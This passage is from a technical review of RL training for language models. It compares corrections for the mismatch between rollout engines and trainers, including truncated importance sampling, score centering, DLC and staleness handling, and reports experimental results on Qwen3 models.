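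The task is also much easier than those on which training usually collapses. Qwen3-30B-A3B already solved 95% of the GSM8K test problems before training, and the rollouts that Yu and colleagues analyzed from the smallest model averaged about 130 tokens. Ratios compound little over such short answers. This may be why the exact token ratio did no obvious harm here, and why Seq-MIS did not outperform TIS, although Luo and colleagues found that it did with long answers.

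Some ablations on the smallest model had larger effects. A fixed cap of 1.13 truncates about as many tokens as CIS does, but average accuracy fell to 8.9% and varied enormously between seeds. A cap of 1 was equally harmful, and both caps did far worse than no correction.

One possible reason is that a cap near 1 lowers the weight of tokens that the engine samples too often but barely raises the weight of those it samples too rarely. Suppose two tokens have trainer probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, both earn a reward of 1, and the engine gives the likelier token a probability of 0.91 half the time and 0.89 the other half. Without weights, the average push on that token's logit is +0.01 in the first case and −0.01 in the second, so the errors cancel. With a cap of 1, the pushes are +0.009 and −0.001, so the likelier token keeps gaining probability even though both tokens earn the same reward.

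In another ablation, Yu and colleagues also raised very small weights to at least $(1+p)/2$, and accuracy fell to 6.0%. This result is harder to explain, because the uncorrected run gave those same tokens an even larger weight of 1 and reached 31.0%. Until someone explains it, the result is weak evidence for any particular account of why CIS works.

### How close do corrections come to an exact engine?

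Measuring how much damage the corrections leave behind requires a baseline with no mismatch. *Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* compares them with such a baseline, VeXact, the engine that matches the trainer exactly. The experiment used Qwen3-1.7B and GRPO with four updates per batch, the setting in which uncorrected runs had failed.

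Two of the runs used only sequence-level rejection, one rejecting answers by the mismatch ratio and the other by the policy ratio with the engine's probability in its denominator. The run that used the mismatch ratio had a higher reward. The study's explanation is that the policy ratio also grows when the weights change, a change that clipping already controls. The mismatch ratio measures only whether the update starts from a distribution close to the one that produced the answers.

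Two other runs, which combined rejection by the mismatch ratio with token-level truncation, tracked the exact run most closely. Truncation limits single extreme tokens that hardly affect an average over the answer, and rejection removes answers in which many smaller gaps have accumulated. Using $K_1$ or $K_3$ for the rejection score made little difference.

The truncation cap was 2 and the rejection limit was 0.001. The study's formulas sum the rejection score over all the tokens in an answer, but a limit of 0.001 on that sum would reject almost every long answer. The runs probably used the average over tokens instead, since Li gives limits of this size for the average.

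This is the best evidence so far that a correction can replace exact arithmetic, but it comes from one small dense model on mathematics problems. The corrected runs also discarded answers after generating them, which wasted computation and may have lost useful information. VeXact eliminates the mismatch, but its training steps took several times as long as ordinary ones in tests by Zhu and colleagues.

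### Choosing the thresholds

The same study objects that developers set these limits largely by trial and error. A rising reward can show that a limit works, but not how close the run is to one without the mismatch. The range of limits in use supports this objection. Zheng and colleagues capped token weights at 5 and the VeXact study at 2, while Li gives typical caps of 1.5 to 5 for tokens and 2 to 10 for whole answers.

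Some methods are more sensitive to the exact choice than others. For CIS, every positive $\lambda$ that Yu and colleagues tried gave an average between 32.5% and 34.8%, always above the uncorrected run. CIS is more sensitive to its second setting, a floor on $1-p$. For nearly certain tokens, the cap is so close to 1 that rounding in the stored log-probabilities would be enough to exceed it, so the method replaces $1-p$ with 0.005 whenever it is smaller. Without this floor, accuracy fell to 29.0%, below the uncorrected run, and with a floor of 0.1 it was 32.2%.

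Developers probably can't choose a good cap just from the share of tokens it affects, though any training system can record that share. The run with a fixed cap of 1.13 truncated 4.3% of tokens and failed, while CIS truncated 3.8% and did well.

A setting that works early in a run may also stop working later. In *AIS*, Zhou, Shao and colleagues (2026) found that the mismatch between an FP8 engine and a BF16 trainer changes during training, and they propose a correction that adapts to it. Zhu and colleagues likewise saw the mismatch grow shortly before their ordinary run collapsed. In such a run, a fixed limit would reject more and more answers before the collapse, which might protect the run or leave it with too little data to recover.

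A more principled way to choose the limits is to use an exact engine. Developers could train a small model once with VeXact, adjust the limits until a corrected run with an ordinary engine follows the same curve, and then use those limits to train the large model. This assumes that limits suited to a small model also suit a large one. MoE models have a much heavier tail of extreme ratios than dense models, which is a reason to doubt that assumption, at least when the small model is dense and the large one is MoE.

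## What if the rollout engine also runs on old weights?

Two programs with matching kernels agree only if they also hold the same weights. In the example from section 1, the engine gave a token a probability of 0.50, while the trainer gave it 0.52 with the same weights and 0.60 after a few updates. Exact arithmetic would make the first two numbers equal, but the third would still differ. Many large systems run with this remaining gap, called staleness, because waiting for fresh weights would leave GPUs idle. Some corrections work well for rounding errors but badly for staleness, and others do the reverse.

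### Why large systems let the engine fall behind

In synchronous training, the trainer waits until every rollout in the batch is finished. If most answers take two minutes and one takes twenty, most of the hardware is idle for eighteen minutes. Asynchronous training keeps both programs busy, because the engine continues generating rollouts while the trainer makes an update whenever enough finished ones have arrived. *Is Anybody Doing Async RL Correctly?* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports a speedup of up to two to three times and lists GLM-5, DeepSeek-V3.2 and MiniMax-M2.5 among the models trained this way. *Relax* reports a speedup of up to 2.77 times for the asynchronous system AReaL.

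The policy lag of a rollout is the number of updates the trainer has made since the engine's weights were current. *Where Does Staleness Accumulate?* (2026) divides it into lag from generation and lag from waiting, which builds up while the finished rollout waits to be used. Suppose an agent starts a task with version 100 of the weights and finishes when the trainer has reached version 103. If the rollout enters an update at version 105, its lag is five versions, three from generation and two from waiting.

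Operators can discard rollouts above a maximum lag, but a tight limit loses some of the speed gained by allowing lag. Huang and colleagues found that a maximum lag of four was nearly as fast as no limit when answers were short, but not when they were long. A looser limit can slow early learning, as larger lags did in *Where Does Staleness Accumulate?* *LoongSage* (2026) explains that limiting the number of rollouts in the system does not limit their lag, because a long request can continue through any number of weight updates.

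### Subtracting the expected score

In September 2026, Marek and Ryabinin proposed a correction called score centering, which removes drift (section 3) directly. An ordinary update multiplies the reward $R$ by the score $s_{y_t}$ of the sampled token. Score centering first subtracts the mean score $\bar s$, the average over the engine's choices at that position:

$$R\,(s_{y_t}-\bar s).$$

In the two-token example from section 3, the trainer gives each token a probability of 0.50, while the engine gives the first 0.52 and the second 0.48. Both tokens earn a reward of 1. Sampling the first token pushes its logit up by 0.50, and sampling the second pushes the first token's logit down by 0.50, so the average push is 0.52 × 0.50 − 0.48 × 0.50 = 0.02. The mean score is also 0.02. Subtracting it changes the pushes to +0.48 and −0.52, which average 0.52 × 0.48 − 0.48 × 0.52 = 0.

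Importance sampling also cancels drift, but it multiplies each token's contribution by a ratio that can be very large. Score centering subtracts a quantity that depends only on the prefix, so a rare token cannot inflate it. The remaining term is the covariance between reward and score, which still reflects the engine's token distribution rather than the trainer's.

The exact average needs the engine's probability for every token in the vocabulary. Qwen3 has about 152,000 tokens, and Marek and Ryabinin calculate that storing all the log-probabilities for 1,024 rollouts of 32,000 tokens would take 20 terabytes. Their engine therefore returns only the 128 most probable tokens, a set they call the head, $H$. For the remaining tokens they use the trainer's probabilities, multiplied by

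$$\kappa=\frac{1-Q_H}{1-P_H},$$

where $Q_H$ and $P_H$ are the total probabilities that the engine and the trainer give to the head. This keeps the overall total at 1. If $Q_H$ is 99.9% and $P_H$ is 99.8%, $\kappa$ is 0.5. Because the trainer's scores average to zero over the whole vocabulary, the sum over the tail equals minus the sum over the head, and only the 128 head tokens appear in the loss:

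$$L=-R\Big(\log p_{y_t}-\sum_{v\in H}\text{sg}\big[q_v-\kappa\,p_v\big]\log p_v\Big).$$

The symbol sg (stop-gradient) means that the trainer treats the bracket as a fixed number. In practice $R$ is the advantage. The method can also follow importance sampling, in which case it subtracts the average of the weighted scores.

Marek and Ryabinin found that 128 tokens, and even 32, worked as well as the full vocabulary. Bai, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Regularized Score Centering*, instead estimated the average from tokens drawn at random from the engine's distribution. Every version they tried, even with only 32 draws, ended with a higher evaluation score than the 128-token approximation, though they ran each setting only once. Random draws add noise but no systematic error, whereas a tail taken from the trainer may be wrong in the same direction each time. Their mathematics runs allowed answers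 of up to 16,384 tokens, compared with 1,024 for Marek and Ryabinin, so a small error could matter more.

The overhead of score centering depends on the engine. It added less than 1% to total training time with Marek and Ryabinin's own sampler. With vLLM, Li and colleagues found that returning 128 log-probabilities per token roughly doubled generation time and made each training step about 17% longer than with importance sampling.

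### Experiments with a deliberately large mismatch

Marek and Ryabinin applied each correction to the same basic algorithm, REINFORCE with group-centered rewards and one update per batch. The Qwen3-0.6B runs on Countdown had an offset in the engine's weights (section 3). Truncated importance sampling (TIS) was stable with the smallest offset but collapsed at about step 180 with the middle one and step 40 with the largest. With the largest offset, only the runs with score centering avoided collapse, whether it was used alone or with TIS or a masking method like IcePop.

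Marek and Ryabinin then tested more realistic sources of mismatch on the same task. With an INT8 engine, score centering did best, alone or in combination. With an engine that received new weights only every 64 steps, the combinations clearly beat score centering alone. They attribute this advantage to the remaining covariance, which TIS partly shifts from the engine's distribution to the trainer's.

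The largest test trained Qwen3-30B-A3B-Base on mathematics for 800 steps with three levels of quantization:

- With an FP8 engine, training was stable even without a correction and reached 58% accuracy on the training problems.
- With an FP4 KV cache, the uncorrected run collapsed within 200 steps. Score centering reached 52% and TIS 51%.
- With an INT8 engine and an INT4 cache, score centering reached 30%, TIS 12% and every other method less than 5%.

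The gap between 30% and 12% is large, and both figures average several seeds, but Marek and Ryabinin deliberately made the mismatch severe. They struggled to find ordinary settings that would separate the best methods within a few GPU hours, so they used large errors and short answers as a stand-in for long training with small errors. This is reasonable if drift just takes longer to build up when the mismatch is mild, but less convincing if small errors change sign as the weights change and partly cancel. Score centering showed no clear advantage at the mildest level, FP8, which is also the format closest to common practice.

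### An error that feeds on itself

Score centering works very well with a quantized engine but less well with a stale one. To explain why, Li and colleagues tracked the two parts of the mismatch separately in October 2026. They trained Qwen3-0.6B and Qwen3-1.7B on Countdown for 40 steps. One engine rounded to FP8 and received new weights after every step. Another used BF16 but kept its initial weights for the whole run.

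The FP8 engine's numerical discrepancy stayed near 0.02 nats per token, while the other engine's staleness grew a hundredfold. When one engine had both problems, its numerical discrepancy was the same size as without staleness.

A constant discrepancy biases each update by about the same amount, and centering removes most of that bias. Staleness behaves differently because the trainer's own updates create it. Let $\Delta_k$ be the total change in the weights since the engine last received a copy, $g_k$ the gradient from on-policy training, and $\eta$ the learning rate. Li and colleagues show that the bias left after a correction is roughly proportional to $\Delta_k$, so that

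$$\Delta_{k+1}\approx(I-\eta M)\,\Delta_k+\eta\,g_k ,$$

where the matrix $M$ depends on the correction. Along a direction in which $M$ acts as a negative number, the existing change amplifies itself. If that number is −2 and the learning rate is 0.01, each step multiplies the change by 1.02. Over 40 steps, that more than doubles a change made at the start. The growth stops only when the engine receives new weights, which resets $\Delta$ to zero.

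The amplification comes from tokens that lead to worse results than the alternatives. Suppose the engine gives such a token a probability of 0.20 and the trainer has already lowered it to 0.05. In on-policy training, the token would appear in 5% of samples. The stale engine still produces it in 20%, so the trainer pushes it down four times as often as it should. An importance weight of 0.05/0.20 = 0.25 corrects this exactly, but score centering has no such weight.

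The measurements fit this explanation. After 20 steps with score centering, the trainer's log-probabilities had fallen by an average of 0.66 nats for tokens with a negative advantage and 0.37 nats for tokens with a positive one. With importance sampling, the two groups were about equal. Li and colleagues also compared how far the weights moved under the two methods. A constant bias would make the difference grow in proportion to the number of steps, while a feedback loop would make it accelerate. It accelerated in all six fits, which covered three runs at each of two learning rates.

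### When importance weights stop working

Importance weights break the loop only while they stay moderate, which the effective sample size from section 8 measures. Huang and colleagues express it as a number of answers, so four answers with equal weights count as four. Four answers with weights of 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 and 3.7 count as only about 1.2, because one answer determines nearly the whole update.

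In two runs that eventually collapsed, with policy lags of 10 and 12, Huang and colleagues saw the effective sample size fall well before the collapse. None of the many existing methods they tried for clipping and masking weights was reliably stable at a lag of 12. Their own method makes the learning rate proportional to the square root of the effective sample size, so a batch with a quarter of the effective sample size gets half the learning rate.

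Li and colleagues apply the measure to single tokens and to staleness alone. The weight is then the policy ratio $r_t$, which averages 1 over the engine's samples, and the effective sample size as a fraction of the batch is

$$\frac{1}{\mathbb{E}[r_t^2]}=\frac{1}{1+\chi^2},$$

with $\chi^2$ the divergence from section 3. In their runs on Qwen3-1.7B, this fraction fell below one half at step 11. From that same step, the model trained with importance sampling began to diverge from on-policy training, and it ended at 0.5% accuracy.

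If the log-ratios were normally distributed, the fraction would have reached one half only at step 14, when the average log-ratio was −0.35 nats. It reached that level when the average was −0.15 nats because a few tokens had very large ratios. The average therefore gives a late warning. However, the threshold of one half is based only on when the failure occurred on one model.

### A correction in three parts

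From this account, Li and colleagues derive the discrepancy-lag correction (DLC), which treats each part of the mismatch differently. The trainer first recomputes the probabilities at the engine's old weights, which separates staleness from numerical discrepancy. It then does three things:

1. It multiplies each token's score by the policy ratio and applies PPO's clipping, with the engine's old weights as the reference. This handles staleness.
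2. It subtracts the engine's average of the clipped, weighted scores, which removes the drift caused by numerical discrepancy.
3. If the effective sample size falls below one half, it copies the current weights to the engine.

The contribution of one token is

$$A_t\Big(m_t r_t s_t-\sum_v q_v m_v r_v s_v\Big),$$

where $m$ is 0 for tokens that clipping removes and 1 for the rest. In practice the sum again uses the top 128 tokens. With fresh weights, every ratio is 1 and DLC becomes score centering. With a stale engine that rounds exactly as the trainer does, it becomes ordinary PPO as long as no ratio reaches the clipping limits.

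Li and colleagues scored the methods by dividing each model's KL divergence from a model trained on-policy by the divergence between two independent on-policy runs. A value near 1 means that the model is about as close to the on-policy model as a second on-policy run would be. The table gives this value at step 40, with test accuracy in parentheses. Accuracy before training was 8.2% for the smaller model and 33.4% for the larger one.

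| Correction | FP8 engine, 0.6B | Stale engine, 0.6B | Stale engine, 1.7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| On-policy training | 1.0 (46.5%) | 1.0 (46.5%) | 1.0 (57.6%) |
| None | 12.7 (26.4%) | 345 (0.2%) | Not tested |
| PPO | 14.3 (26.2%) | 699 (0.0%) | Not tested |
| TIS | 0.7 (43.2%) | 4.5 (20.9%) | 115 (0.5%) |
| Score centering | 0.8 (46.5%) | 31.7 (12.2%) | 7.6 (15.9%) |
| TIS and score centering | 1.1 (46.0%) | 2.1 (32.0%) | Not tested |
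| TIS, new weights at one half | Not tested | Not tested | 2.6 (36.6%) |
| DLC | Not tested | 1.9 (31.7%) | 0.6 (51.9%) |

DLC's best result is on the 1.7B model, where each of its three runs copied the weights once in 40 steps. Without that copy, two of the three runs collapsed. The usual measurements did not show these collapses, because on the engine's text the failed models still looked close to on-policy training. The failed models' own answers had shrunk to about 26 tokens and relied on tokens that the old engine would almost never have produced, and reweighting the engine's samples cannot correct tokens that are not in those samples.

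It is less clear that DLC beats the simpler combination of TIS and score centering. The two were level on the 0.6B model, and Li and colleagues did not test the combination on the 1.7B model. On Qwen3-8B, with one run per method, the combination reached 51.8%, DLC 49.6% and on-policy training 55.3%. Score centering alone reached 51.4% despite a divergence of 89, so a large divergence doesn't always mean a bad model.

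DLC is also slow in its current form. A step on the 1.7B model took 113 seconds, compared with 53 for TIS and 50 for on-policy training, mostly because of the extra pass at the old weights. About 19 of those seconds come from a redundant computation in verl. In a more typical asynchronous setup, the engine received new weights after every step and could be at most four versions behind. There, DLC reached 55.9% at 80 seconds per step, and TIS reached 52.9% at 44. Asynchronous training is meant to save time, so this overhead could cancel much of its benefit.

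All of these runs lasted 40 steps and had answers of at most 377 tokens. In other experiments, training with ordinary engines took hundreds of steps to collapse, so these results are little evidence of whether DLC would stay stable that long.

### Why PPO clipping survives staleness in one study and fails in another

Marek and Ryabinin found that PPO coped with a rollout engine whose weights were up to 64 steps old but collapsed when the engine was quantized. They suggest that PPO's clipping suits ratios that come from changes in the weights, not from rounding. However, PPO was the worst of the methods that Li and colleagues tested with an engine running on old weights.

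Li and colleagues trace the difference to the denominator of the ratio that PPO clips, which determines what the clipping can detect:

| Probability in the denominator | What the ratio measures |
|---|---|
| The engine's own, recorded during sampling | Staleness and numerical discrepancy |
| The trainer's, at the engine's old weights | Staleness |
| The trainer's, just before the current batch | Changes made within this batch |

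Suppose the engine's old weights gave a token in a wrong answer a probability of 0.50. Earlier batches have lowered the trainer's probability to 0.30, and the current batch lowers it to 0.29. The ratio to the old weights is 0.58, which is below the usual limit of 0.8, so the token stops contributing to the update. If the ratio is instead measured against the trainer's weights at the start of the batch, it is 0.97, and training keeps lowering the probability. Each new batch resets that reference while the engine still generates the token half the time, so the limit never stops the decline from one batch to the next.

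Li and colleagues used the policy at the start of the batch as the reference for clipping, and clipping did not protect their stale runs. PPO ended at 699 times the normal divergence, compared with 534 times for the same updates without clipping. Marek and Ryabinin used the probabilities recorded by the rollout engine as the reference, so their clipping responded to staleness.

The explanation is less complete for quantized engines. Li and colleagues argue that PPO fails with these engines because the numerical discrepancy lies outside the ratio. That fits their runs, in which PPO did about as well as no correction. But in Marek and Ryabinin's runs, the discrepancy was inside the ratio because the denominator came from the engine. Phantom clipping (section 7) more likely caused PPO to fail in those runs, since rounding alone can push a ratio past the limit. Running PPO with each denominator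 and changing nothing else would test this directly. Li and colleagues tested the old-weights reference only as part of DLC, which has other protections.

Clipping changes relative to a recent copy of the trainer can still work if another factor in the loss accounts for the rest of the staleness. Bai and colleagues tested a method that uses the recent copy's probability divided by the rollout engine's as this factor, and it was among their strongest baselines.

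### Agents and long runs

Token-level corrections don't change the engine's prefixes and continuations (section 8), and Bai and colleagues argue that this matters most for agents. In the survival game Crafter, collecting a resource helps only if the player later uses it. If the old policy rarely uses the resource, collecting it looks worthless, even if the new policy would use it well.

Their remedy adds a penalty to score centering that keeps the trainer's next-token distribution $p$ close to the engine's $q$:

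$$\beta\,\text{KL}(p\,\|\,q)=\beta\sum_v p_v\log\frac{p_v}{q_v}.$$

The penalty doesn't correct the old continuations. It keeps the two policies similar enough for the old continuations to remain informative. Bai and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Base on six interactive tasks with an FP8 engine that received new weights every 64 updates. These are average final scores over three seeds:

| Task | TIS | TIS and score centering | Importance weights and PPO clipping | TIS, score centering and penalty |
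|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebShop | 0.0 | 52.2 | 74.8 | 74.8 |
| TextWorld Cooking | 19.8 | 92.1 | 99.7 | 99.95 |
| AppWorld | 0.0 | 12.3 | 9.4 | 14.0 |
| BabyAI | 0.0 | 0.3 | 1.8 | 18.1 |
| Crafter | 0.6 | 3.3 | 9.3 | 14.2 |
| Craftax | 0.4 | 3.2 | 4.0 | 4.7 |

The penalty clearly helped on BabyAI and Crafter. On WebShop and TextWorld, PPO clipping with importance weights did equally well. The difference on AppWorld was smaller than the variation between seeds. On mathematics with a dense 8B model, adding the penalty changed accuracy by less than one point.

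Another option is to discard rollouts that have become too old to trust. Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *FlashREINFORCE*, treat each sampled token as a yes-or-no event and compute

$$d_t=q_t\log\frac{q_t}{p_t}+(1-q_t)\log\frac{1-q_t}{1-p_t},$$

where $q_t$ and $p_t$ are the engine's and trainer's probabilities for that token. If the average over a rollout exceeds a threshold, the trainer drops the whole rollout. For a token that has moved from 0.50 to 0.60, $d_t$ is 0.02. They recommend a threshold of 0.05 but used between 0.001 and 0.01 in their reported experiments. In earlier runs they had accepted only geometric-mean ratios between 0.999 and 1.001, the typical limits from section 8, which rejected up to 99% of the data and led to a collapse.

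With this filter and token weights, but no score centering, a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained stably for 6,000 updates at a lag of about four. Without the filter, accuracy stopped improving after about 4,000 updates. Qwen3-30B-A3B ran for 1,450 updates at a lag of eight, with router replay. These runs are far longer than the ones used to test score centering and DLC, and they show that training on moderately stale rollouts does not require centering.

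Sakhi, Arzhantsev and colleagues (2026), in *Off-Policy Learning to Reason Works Because It Is More Pessimistic*, dispense with importance weights altogether. For an answer $y$ with advantage $A$, they maximize

$$A\log\pi(y)-\frac{\beta}{2}\Big(\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y)}\Big)^2 ,$$

which rewards good answers but penalizes any large move away from the old policy. With a suitable choice of advantage, the best answers gain probability more slowly than under the usual KL penalty, so a few lucky samples cannot take over. Their version was more stable at large lags than an earlier method of the same type.

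### Matching the correction to the source

When the engine rounds coarsely but has current weights, score centering is the correction best supported by the evidence, though TIS does about as well until the rounding becomes severe. When the engine's weights are stale, the correction needs a ratio that compares the trainer with the weights that generated the rollout, used either as an importance weight or inside PPO's clipping. Adding score centering to that ratio usually helped in the short Countdown runs. For agents, the evidence favors also limiting how far the trainer's and engine's policies can diverge, with a penalty, a filter or more frequent weight transfers.

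How stale an engine is depends less on the number of updates than on how far they moved the policy. Training an MoE on mathematics, Bai and colleagues found score centering alone better than the combination with TIS when the engine received new weights every 64 or 256 updates, and worse only at 512. They also trained software agents at two learning rates, with one run for each method. The lag was about the same, but with TIS and score centering, doubling the learning rate roughly doubled the gap in log-probabilities. The scores on SWE-bench Verified were:

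| Correction | Learning rate 10⁻⁶ | Learning rate 2 × 10⁻⁶ |
|---|---|---|
| Importance sampling without a cap | 57.1 | 0.4 |
| TIS | 52.3 | 51.5 |
| Score centering | 58.5 | 21.1 |
| TIS and score centering | 59.1 | 36.0 |
| Score centering and penalty | 61.1 | 47.9 |
| TIS, score centering and penalty | 54.8 | 54.5 |

At the lower rate, score centering did better than TIS, and the penalty made their combination worse. At the higher rate, TIS alone beat both versions of score centering without the penalty. An operator who picks a correction by counting updates could therefore pick the wrong one. The measured gap in log-probabilities or the effective sample size is a better guide.
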